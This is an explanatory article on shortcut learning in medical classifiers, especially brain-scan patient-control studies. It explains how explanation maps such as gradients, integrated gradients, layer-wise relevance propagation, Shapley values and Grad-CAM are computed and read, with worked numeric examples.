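# Detecting shortcut learning in medical classifiers with explanation maps

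## What is shortcut learning, and why are patient-control studies prone to it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a feature other than the one its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In medicine, the model is often a classifier, a program that sorts scans or recordings into classes such as "patient" and "healthy control". It may sort them correctly while learning little about the disease, because patients tend to differ from controls in many other ways, such as being older, taking medication, or finding it harder to lie still in a scanner. Such a classifier could be much less accurate in a hospital than in the published results. One way to look for the problem is an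 explanation map, an image that scores each part of a scan by its contribution to the model's output.

Much of the literature calls this failure the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the questioner, and that he failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer.

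### Brain scans and the language network

A patient-control study compares people who have a diagnosis with people who do not. When the diagnosis concerns the brain, the data often come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Structural MRI shows the brain's anatomy at a resolution of about a millimetre. Over several minutes, functional MRI (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity with a delay of a few seconds. Researchers can use an fMRI recording to compute functional connectivity, the degree to which activity in two regions rises and falls together, usually measured as a correlation.

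The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, on the left side in most people, that respond to spoken, written or signed language. Researchers can find it in one person with a few minutes of fMRI by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to pronounceable nonsense words (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024, *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*). Activity in these areas is so strongly correlated that researchers can also identify the network from functional connectivity alone. A classifier trained on connectivity data may therefore receive information about the language network even when the volunteers did no language task.

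### Why training rewards any difference between the groups

To train a classifier, researchers give it many scans with known labels, say *y* = 1 for a patient and *y* = 0 for a control. For each scan the model outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the scan belongs to a patient. Training then adjusts the model's internal weights, step by step, so as to lower the average penalty over all *N* scans:

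L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The training penalty is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. It is calculated only from labels and predictions, so a model can lower it by using any property of the scan that separates patients from controls, whether or not illness causes the difference. Older methods required researchers to choose the input features beforehand. Smucny, Shi and Davidson (2022) explain in *Deep Learning in Neuroimaging* that deep networks build their own features from the raw data, so they can use differences that nobody thought of.

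A model may prefer a shortcut even when the disease is also visible in the scan. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two reasons. The shortcut may be easier to learn, or it may be less noisy than the signs of disease and so predict the label better in the available data. Psychiatric imaging seems especially prone to the second problem. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* notes that large studies have found only small anatomical differences between people with depression and controls. A scanner, by contrast, can leave much the same trace in every image it produces.

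Like the training formula, the usual measures of success reflect how well a classifier's output matches the labels, whatever the reason for the match. Sensitivity is the share of patients whom the classifier labels as patients, and specificity is the share of controls whom it labels as controls. *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI* reports a classifier of major depression with a sensitivity of 74.3% and a specificity of 72.3%. Both measures depend on the threshold above which a score counts as "patient". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

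### Disease signals, shortcuts, confounders and off-target features

The disease signal is the change in the body that the disease produces and that the classifier is meant to detect. In Alzheimer's disease, it might be the loss of tissue in the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory. A shortcut is any other feature that predicts the label in the study's data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists chest drains, a well-known example, along with surgical skin markings in photographs of moles. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can identify many treated patients by the drain and miss the untreated ones, who need the diagnosis most.

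A confounder is a variable that affects the image and is also associated with the diagnosis. Age is the standard example, because brains shrink somewhat in healthy ageing and Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, point out that a brain scan should be judged by whether it improves the diagnosis beyond what age already gives, since asking a patient's age costs much less than a scan. The shortcut is the trace that the confounder leaves in the image, such as the enlarged fluid spaces of an ageing brain.

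Off-target features are real biological differences between the groups that are not specific to the condition being studied. Suppose volunteers listen to a story during fMRI, and many of the patients are tired or preoccupied and follow it less well than the controls. The language network then responds more strongly in the controls, and a classifier can recognise them by that response. The difference is in the brain, not the equipment, but a bad night's sleep or an unrelated illness might produce it too.

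Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task and on what the model does with the feature. The enlarged fluid spaces, for example, are a legitimate cue for a model built to estimate age. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes shortcut learning from a spurious correlation, which can exist in the data without the model using it. It adds that being able to read the scanner or hospital out of a model's internal representation does not prove that its diagnoses rely on them. The differences between two groups are therefore only possible shortcuts.

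### How patients and controls come to differ

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) name scanning protocols, scanner artefacts, demographic imbalance and hospital workflow as sources of shortcuts. A patient-control study can be affected by all four at once.

Patient-control studies are prone to shortcut learning partly because they recruit the two groups differently. Patients come from clinics, while controls may answer an advertisement or work at the university that runs the study, so the groups can easily differ in age, proportion of women and years of education. Some early collections of chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19 even put adults in one group and children in the other. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* removed this mismatch, but its models could still exploit differences between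 the sources of the images. The possible reasons it gives include that very sick patients lie down for an X-ray while others stand, and that a COVID-19 ward may have its own machine.

Medication is harder to balance, because controls seldom take the drugs that patients take. In *Structural neuroimaging biomarkers for obsessive-compulsive disorder in the ENIGMA-OCD consortium*, Bruin, Taylor and colleagues (2020) pooled structural brain measurements from 2,304 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 2,068 controls. Their classifiers barely separated patients from controls, but separated medicated from unmedicated patients with an AUC of 0.74 from brain data alone. However, several research sites had only medicated patients and others only unmedicated ones, so the effects of medication and site are very hard to separate in this sample. Age, sex and site gave an AUC of 0.84 on the same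 task without any brain data. When the researchers subtracted the effects of those three variables from the brain data, the AUC fell to 0.59, which was not reliably above chance. These results weaken the evidence for their conclusion that medication is associated with widespread differences in brain anatomy.

Patients and controls may also behave differently in the scanner. Patients tend to move their heads more, which distorts the signal systematically, and Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that a supposed marker of disease may mostly reflect head motion. During a task, patients may also be slower, make more errors or give up sooner, which changes their brain activity.

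Scans also differ depending on where and when they were made. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work that pooled 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies and identified the source study of a scan with 71.5% accuracy; with 17 studies of equal size, guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. "Site" here covers the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruits. The paper also cites a finding that the differences due to equipment and those due to recruitment were each about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study. In an analysis of UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, *A comprehensive analysis of APOE genotype effects on human brain structure* adjusts for the month of the scan because the measurements drift over time. *Amplitudes of resting-state functional networks*, which uses the same resource, adjusts for 184 nuisance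 variables, of which 118 concern the site, date and time of scanning. If a team scans its patients in the first year of a project and its controls in the second, a classifier could use this drift to tell the two groups apart.

Software can add differences between patients' and controls' images after the scan. A team should process both groups with the same program, but even then it can leave different traces in images of different brains. This happens with skull-stripping, which removes everything but the brain from the image.

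### Why a held-out test set does not reveal the problem

Researchers test a classifier on scans it was not trained on. They either set some participants aside as a held-out test set or use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This guards against memorisation of the training examples but not against shortcuts, because a random split leaves the same bias in both the training and test data.

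Suppose a study scans 100 patients, 80 on scanner A and 20 on scanner B, and 100 controls, 20 on A and 80 on B. The rule "scanner A means patient" would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 80% and an AUC of 0.8. It would score about the same on a randomly held-out fifth of the participants. At a new hospital with only scanner A, it would label everyone a patient, and its AUC would be 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues produced the same effect with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A simple network did well on new images with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes.

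The best-known medical demonstration of shortcut learning uses chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on images from two American institutions: Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, where that ranking cannot help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 and 0.733.

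A performance gap between hospitals could have other causes, such as differences in how each one labels its images. So Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the training hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on held-out images rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The network could also identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from either one, but the experiment is stronger evidence of shortcut learning because it ties the inflated score to the association between hospital and disease.

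Speech recordings provide an even clearer example. The Pitt corpus, a standard data set for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech, contains interviews in which patients and healthy controls describe a picture. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a model on only the silences in these recordings. Its accuracy was 98.9% in five-fold cross-validation, with no speaker in both the training and the test data. The same procedure on silences from a Mandarin data set gave 57.3%. After the researchers reduced the background noise and evened out the volume of the Pitt recordings, accuracy on the silences fell to 63.1%. Accuracy on the full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82%, close to the results on other data sets. Recording conditions had differed between patients and controls, so the model could score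 well in cross-validation by detecting those conditions rather than the disease.

Testing on data from an outside source reveals more. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. The drop was smaller in the study of obsessive-compulsive disorder. When Bruin and colleagues mixed all sites in both training and test data, their classifiers had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.62. When they left out one site at a time and tested on it, the AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, and no classifier did reliably better than chance. Some of that loss may come from real differences among patients and scanning methods, so a drop at a new site does not by itself show that a model uses a shortcut.

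Such checks remain uncommon. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that most current machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. The review covered 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 of them closely, sorting them into methods for detecting the effect and methods for reducing it. The figure of 37 does not measure how many studies run a check.

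## How is an explanation map computed, and what do its numbers mean?

The input to a brain-scan classifier is usually a three-dimensional image made up of small cubes called voxels. An explanation map gives each voxel a number, which researchers can display as a colour over the anatomy. Each map describes a single scan, and combining maps from many people is a separate step.

*Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) sorts the methods neuroimaging researchers use into three families. Sensitivity analyses measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each voxel. Reference-based methods compare the scan with a neutral input. Backward decompositions divide the output among the inputs, working back layer by layer.

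Most of these methods explain a score rather than a probability. A patient-control classifier with one output unit first calculates a score *f*, which can be any number, and then converts it into the probability *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of *f* = 0 gives *p* = 0.5, positive scores mean "patient", and negative scores mean "control". The score is better to explain than *p* because *p* hardly changes once the model is confident, even if *f* changes a lot. Explaining the score also gives the numbers in a map a unit, since adding 1 to *f* multiplies the odds of "patient" by about 2.7.

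### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a model receives only two measurements per person: *x₁*, the amount of tissue lost from the hippocampus, and *x₂*, the strength of the language network's response to a story. It has two hidden units, which pass positive values on and turn negative values into zero. This operation, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is standard in image networks. With invented weights, the model is:

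h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂)

f = h₁ − h₂

For a person with *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 2, the model computes h₁ = 1, h₂ = 3 and f = −2. This makes *p* about 0.12, so the model labels the person a control. An explanation method has to quantify how much each measurement contributed to that result.

### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The gradient, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes as one input changes and the others stay fixed. Software computes it for every voxel at once by working backwards through the network. Training uses much the same procedure, but to work out how to change the weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to make "saliency maps" of image classifiers.

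In the small network, raising *x₁* by one unit would raise h₁ by 3 and lower h₂ by 1, so the gradient for tissue loss is 3 + 1 = 4. Raising *x₂* by one unit would lower h₁ by 1 and raise h₂ by 2, so the gradient for the language response is −1 − 2 = −3. As a check, raising *x₁* from 1 to 1.01 moves the score from −2 to −1.96, which is 4 times the change in *x₁*. These gradients hold only near the person's actual values, because a larger change could switch a hidden unit off.

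A gradient can therefore miss a very important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. A diagnostic model's gradient could likewise miss a badly shrunken hippocampus if further shrinkage no longer changed the model's score.

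Gradient maps also look noisy, with isolated bright pixels that seem to have no pattern. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced part of this to the gradient itself. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the gradient for a single pixel still fluctuated sharply. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this *n* times and take the average:

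SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂x

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's intensity range worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image changed little. The paper judges the results mostly by eye and acknowledges that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might accurately show what the network uses, so a smoother map may be easier to read without being more accurate.

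*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics, shows that if the gradients keep their signs, SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at each point is the original model's average score over noisy neighbours. Many programs average absolute values instead, and the result is not the gradient of any such smoothed model. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some noisy copies contain values that no real image could have, and that these copies introduce extra noise into the map.

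### From sensitivity to a share of the score

Researchers can estimate how much an input contributed to the score by multiplying its gradient by its value. The estimate is exact in a linear model, because the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and each input's gradient is its weight. For the person above, gradient times input gives 4 × 1 = 4 for tissue loss and −3 × 2 = −6 for the language response, which add up to the score of −2.

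Sensitivity and contribution now rank the two features in opposite order. The score is more sensitive to tissue loss (4 against −3), but the language response contributed more to it (−6 against 4) because this person's response was strong. Both rankings are correct, and which one a researcher needs depends on the question. Sensitivity shows what would change the prediction, while contribution helps to check a suspicion that the model recognised this control by the language network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls sensitivity "local" and contribution "global". Other authors use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, so the word alone does not identify the method.

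Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the input always gives an input of zero a contribution of zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Preprocessing determines which values become zero. *When Explanations Lie*, a MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial on medical images, rescales chest X-rays so that black is −1 and medium grey is 0. If a team instead rescales each voxel so that its average over all participants is zero, the map can't highlight voxels with average values.

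### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, makes this reference point explicit. It compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′*, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition, an uninformative input, such as a black image, for which the model's score is near zero. The calculation has four steps:

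1. Choose a baseline *x′*.
2. Create a series of inputs that change in equal steps from *x′* to *x*.
3. Compute the gradient at each step and average the results for each voxel.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the voxel's value in *x* and in *x′*.

With infinitely many steps, the contribution of input *i* is:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here *t* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual scan. Averaging the gradient along this path solves the problem of the flat function above. As the input goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in input, 2, gives 1, which is the full change in output.

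The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. At each point on the path, the score changes at a rate equal to each input's gradient times its total change, summed over all inputs. Adding up this rate along the whole path gives the total change in the score. Comparing the computed sum with f(x) − f(x′) therefore checks the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the two within 5% of each other, and they advise using more steps if the gap is larger.

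Changing the baseline can produce a very different map. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the same result as before for the small network, 4 and −6. Suppose instead that the baseline is the average participant, with values (1, 1). The model's score there is 2 − 1 = 1, so the map must account for a drop from 1 to −2. Tissue loss gets 0 because this person has the average amount, and the language response gets all of the −3. The (0, 0) map shows how the features produced the score, while the (1, 1) map shows why the score differs from the average participant's. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with a model that multiplies two features, and conclude that both answers are valid for their own baselines.

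A brain scan has no obvious neutral input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for photographs because it contains no objects. But an all-zero scan contains no brain, and the path from it starts with faint images unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey warn that the gradients for these images may be arbitrary because training never constrained them. The alternatives they list include using the average input or a blurred copy of the image as the baseline, and repeating the calculation with many real examples as baselines. In their fMRI study, Thomas and colleagues averaged two maps, one computed from an all-zero baseline and the other from the average of the data set.

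The straight path is also a choice, since other paths between the same two points satisfy completeness but may divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide new sets of assumptions that uniquely determine the method. These proofs show that integrated gradients follows from certain principles, but the researcher decides whether those principles suit a diagnostic question.

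### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score *f* among the voxels. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to *f*. LRP then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed, until all of the relevance has reached the voxels. The total should stay the same from layer to layer.

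Write zᵢⱼ for what unit *i* supplied to unit *j*, its activation times the connecting weight. The epsilon rule is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) ] Rⱼ

Here zⱼ is the total input to unit *j*, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the small network, with ε close to zero, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The score of −2 consists of +1 from h₁ and −3 from h₂, so those are their relevances.
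2. The value of h₁ came from +3 (tissue loss) and −2 (language response). Its relevance of 1 therefore splits into 3 and −2.
3. The value of h₂ came from −1 (tissue loss) and +4 (language response). Its relevance of −3 splits into 1 and −4.
4. Tissue loss receives 3 + 1 = 4, and the language response receives −2 − 4 = −6.

These are the same numbers that gradient times input produced. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in any network whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, apart from the small effect of ε. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends gradient times input as the better way to compute the epsilon rule, because it involves no division and so needs no ε. A study that reports both maps for a ReLU network has therefore not confirmed its finding with two independent methods.

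The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs to a unit separately. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) writes it as:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁻ ] Rⱼ,  with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative contributions. With α = 1 and β = 0, only inputs that raised a unit's activation receive relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, inputs that lowered it also receive relevance, with the opposite sign. Researchers often combine rules. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule to the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers below it.

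Doing the same in the small network changes the map. With α = 1 and β = 0, all of h₁'s relevance goes to tissue loss and all of h₂'s goes to the language response, which gives 1 and −3. With α = 2 and β = 1, the result is 5 and −7. Every version adds up to −2, but the language response looks three times as important as tissue loss with the first setting and 1.4 times as important with the second. A correct total therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible division among the inputs. Bach and colleagues made this point with a scheme that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against the prediction.

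A published "LRP map" is hard to interpret unless the paper states the rule used for each layer. A rule's parameters can also be confusing because software packages write them differently. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) requires α + β = 1, so the setting that others write as α = 2, β = 1 becomes α = 2, β = −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that LRP can give different maps for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, so a map depends partly on how the network is wired. The objection applies to rules such as alpha-beta. It does not apply to the epsilon rule in ReLU networks, at least in the form that Ancona and colleagues analyse, because the rule is then equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the input and how the output changes with it.

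### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the inputs. The method adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the score when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, *d* is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that are already present, and v(S) is the score when only those are present. In the small network, an absent input has the value 0. Adding tissue loss first raises the score from 0 to 3, and adding it second raises the score from −4 to −2. These increases of 3 and 2 average 2.5, and the same procedure gives −4.5 for the language response.

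These values also add up to −2, but they differ from those of integrated gradients because they are computed from large jumps in the inputs rather than a gradual path. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits only the input with value 1, because that input limits the output along the whole path, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

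An exact calculation for *d* inputs requires the score for each of their 2 to the power *d* combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. For models with more inputs, researchers use programs, many of them called SHAP, that sample combinations or use other approximations. They can also reduce the number of inputs by treating each brain region as one.

Deciding what "absent" means is harder when inputs are correlated, as activity in the language areas is. Changing only one area to a reference value may produce a pattern that no real brain shows. The alternative is to estimate the missing area's likely activity from the other areas, but then an area the model ignores can receive credit because its activity predicts that of an area the model uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement about which method to prefer. Using a reference value seems better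 suited to finding shortcuts, since the aim is to learn what the model itself uses.

All the results for the same person and the same model are:

| Method | Tissue loss | Language response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −3 | no meaning |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
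| LRP, epsilon rule | 4 | −6 | −2 |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 in the lower layer | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| LRP, α = 2 and β = 1 in the lower layer | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| Shapley values, absent inputs set to 0 | 2.5 | −4.5 | −2 |

### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, names Grad-CAM as one of the most common ways to make a saliency map. The method works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each location. Later layers combine these patterns into more complex ones, usually on smaller grids.

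Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most complex but still have a location. For each feature map Aₖ in that layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all Z cells of the grid. The average is the map's weight, wₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(cell)

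Grad-CAM = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ )

Finally, the program enlarges the grid to the size of the original image by interpolating between cells. In the image networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid had 14 × 14 cells. The enlarged map looks smooth, but it contains no more detail than those 196 numbers.

The loss of detail is worse in three dimensions. The networks of Thomas and colleagues have three or four convolutional layers, each of which halves the resolution in every direction. Their scans have voxels 2 mm wide, so the cells of the last grid are about 16 mm apart after three layers and 32 mm apart after four. A 32 mm cube contains 4,096 voxels and measures 32,768 cubic millimetres. *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues, 2021) reports an average hippocampal volume of 6,235 cubic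 millimetres for the healthy controls used to train its Alzheimer's model, less than a fifth of the volume of that cube. Each cell also draws on voxels outside its own cube, because the filters overlap.

At this scale, Grad-CAM may show that a model used something in the left temporal lobe, but it cannot separate the language areas from the neighbouring areas that process sound. Dyrba and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps of Alzheimer's models had much lower resolution than maps from other methods and lost much of their regional detail. Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps then distinguish less well between classes. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by a gradient-type map of the individual voxels. The result looks sharper, but all the fine detail comes from the voxel map.

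### Evidence for "patient" and evidence for "control"

If a model has one output unit and its score for "patient" is f, its score for "control" is −f. Switching the class therefore reverses every sign in a map made with signed gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. For example, if a strong response in the language network raises the model's score for "control", that network will have negative values in the map for "patient".

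Some methods hide these opposing effects. A program that kept only the positive part of the gradient-times-input map would show 4 for tissue loss and nothing for the language response, although the language response is the reason the model labelled this person a control. A program that took absolute values would show 4 and 6, so both inputs would look important, but the map would not show that they have opposite effects. The gradient maps of Thomas and colleagues use absolute values, as do those in many standard programs.

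Grad-CAM discards negative values in its last step. If one feature map has a value of 3 over the hippocampus and a weight of 0.5, and another has a value of 4 over the language areas and a weight of −1, the weighted values are 1.5 and −4, so the map for "patient" shows only the hippocampus. Running the method again on the negated score, −f, reverses the signs of the weights, and the map then shows only the language areas. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative values because, in a photograph with several objects, they probably belong to something else, but in a two-class diagnosis they support the other diagnosis.

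The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 can produce a more confusing error. If a program applies it to every layer of the small network, starting from the score of −2, all the relevance goes to h₁, the only hidden unit with a positive contribution, and from there to tissue loss. The map then assigns −2 to tissue loss and 0 to the language response, so it attributes the "control" label to the only input that counted against that label. Starting from −f instead correctly assigns 0 to tissue loss and 2 to the language response. With such rules, researchers should explain the class that the model predicted.

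When a network has separate outputs for "patient" and "control", the map should explain the difference between the two scores, because the probabilities depend only on that difference. A region that adds 5 to both scores has no effect on the diagnosis, but it appears strongly in the separate maps of each score. It does not appear in a map of the difference.

In gradient times input and integrated gradients, a negative value means that the region's difference from zero or from the baseline, respectively, lowered the score. Unusually weak activity can have this effect if the model associates strong activity with patients, but a negative value does not by itself mean that the region is less active.

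The colours need a legend because conventions vary. Ancona and colleagues describe red as evidence for a class and blue as evidence against it. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive values and red for negative ones in maps for a model that grades diabetic eye disease. Programs also tend to stretch each map to fill the colour range, and *When Explanations Lie* warns that weak and strong maps then look equally intense. Contributions of 4 and −6 would produce the same picture as 0.04 and −0.06, although the smaller contributions would barely change the score.

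## What does it mean if a model recognises controls by their language network?

A classifier with two classes can learn what the healthy controls look like and label everyone else a patient, without learning what the disease looks like. This works within a study because everyone there who lacks the controls' pattern has the diagnosis. The training penalty and the AUC do not show whether a model does this or detects the disease.

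A model that recognises controls by their language network may label people outside the study as patients even if they don't have the disease. Someone with another illness, or a healthy person who slept badly, may lack the controls' pattern, and the model would then label them a patient. A model that detects signs of the disease would find none and label them a control. Studies often exclude such people, but clinics see many of them.

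The story-listening study described earlier, in which tired patients follow the story less well, could produce a model that recognises controls by their language network. If its explanation maps show large values in that network with a sign that favours "control", the model may have detected a language deficit caused by the disease, or only that tired patients paid less attention to the story. A search of PubMed, arXiv and the wider web found no published study of exactly this case, so the example below is invented, and the real cases after it resemble it only in part.

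### An invented model with one input

Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls and takes one measurement from each person: *x*, the strength of the language network's response to the story. The response averages 1.0 in controls and 0.4 in patients. In both groups it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the groups overlap. The AUC is:

AUC = Φ( (1.0 − 0.4) / (0.5 × √2) ) = Φ(0.85) ≈ 0.80

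Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The √2 is there because the AUC compares two randomly chosen people, and both of their responses vary.

With enough data, a classifier would approach the best possible score for this problem, the logarithm of the odds that a person with response *x* is a patient. For two normal distributions with the same spread, that score is a straight line:

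f = [ (x − 1.0)² − (x − 0.4)² ] / (2 × 0.5²) = −2.4x + 1.68

The score is zero at *x* = 0.7, halfway between the two averages. People with a weaker response count as patients and people with a stronger one as controls, which gives a sensitivity and a specificity of about 73% each. The map for this model has only one value, and that value depends on the baseline:

| Person | Response *x* | Score *f* | Probability of "patient" | Map value, baseline 0 | Map value, baseline 0.7 |
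|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | −0.96 | +0.72 |
| Typical control | 1.0 | −0.72 | 0.33 | −2.40 | −0.72 |
| Healthy volunteer who fell asleep | 0 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0 | +1.68 |

With a baseline of zero, the typical patient's map shows −0.96 in the language network. That counts as evidence for "control", although the model labels this person a patient. The evidence for "patient" comes from the constant, 1.68, which isn't tied to any part of the brain and so doesn't appear in the map. The model labels everyone a patient unless their language network response is above 0.7.

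With a baseline of 0.7, the same region in the same person shows +0.72. The map now attributes the "patient" label to an unusually weak language response. The model has not changed, so the sign of the value in a patient's map does not show whether the model recognises controls or patients. The sleeping volunteer's result is more informative, because the model rates this healthy person as more likely to be a patient than it rates the typical patient.

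A neural network can be even more one-sided. Suppose its score is f = 1 − 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5), so its only hidden unit switches on when the response exceeds 0.5. A typical control then scores −1, and everyone with a response below 0.5 scores 1. A typical patient is in the second group, so the gradient is zero and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives a blank map. Controls' maps would show the language network clearly, but a researcher who inspected only the patients' maps would miss it.

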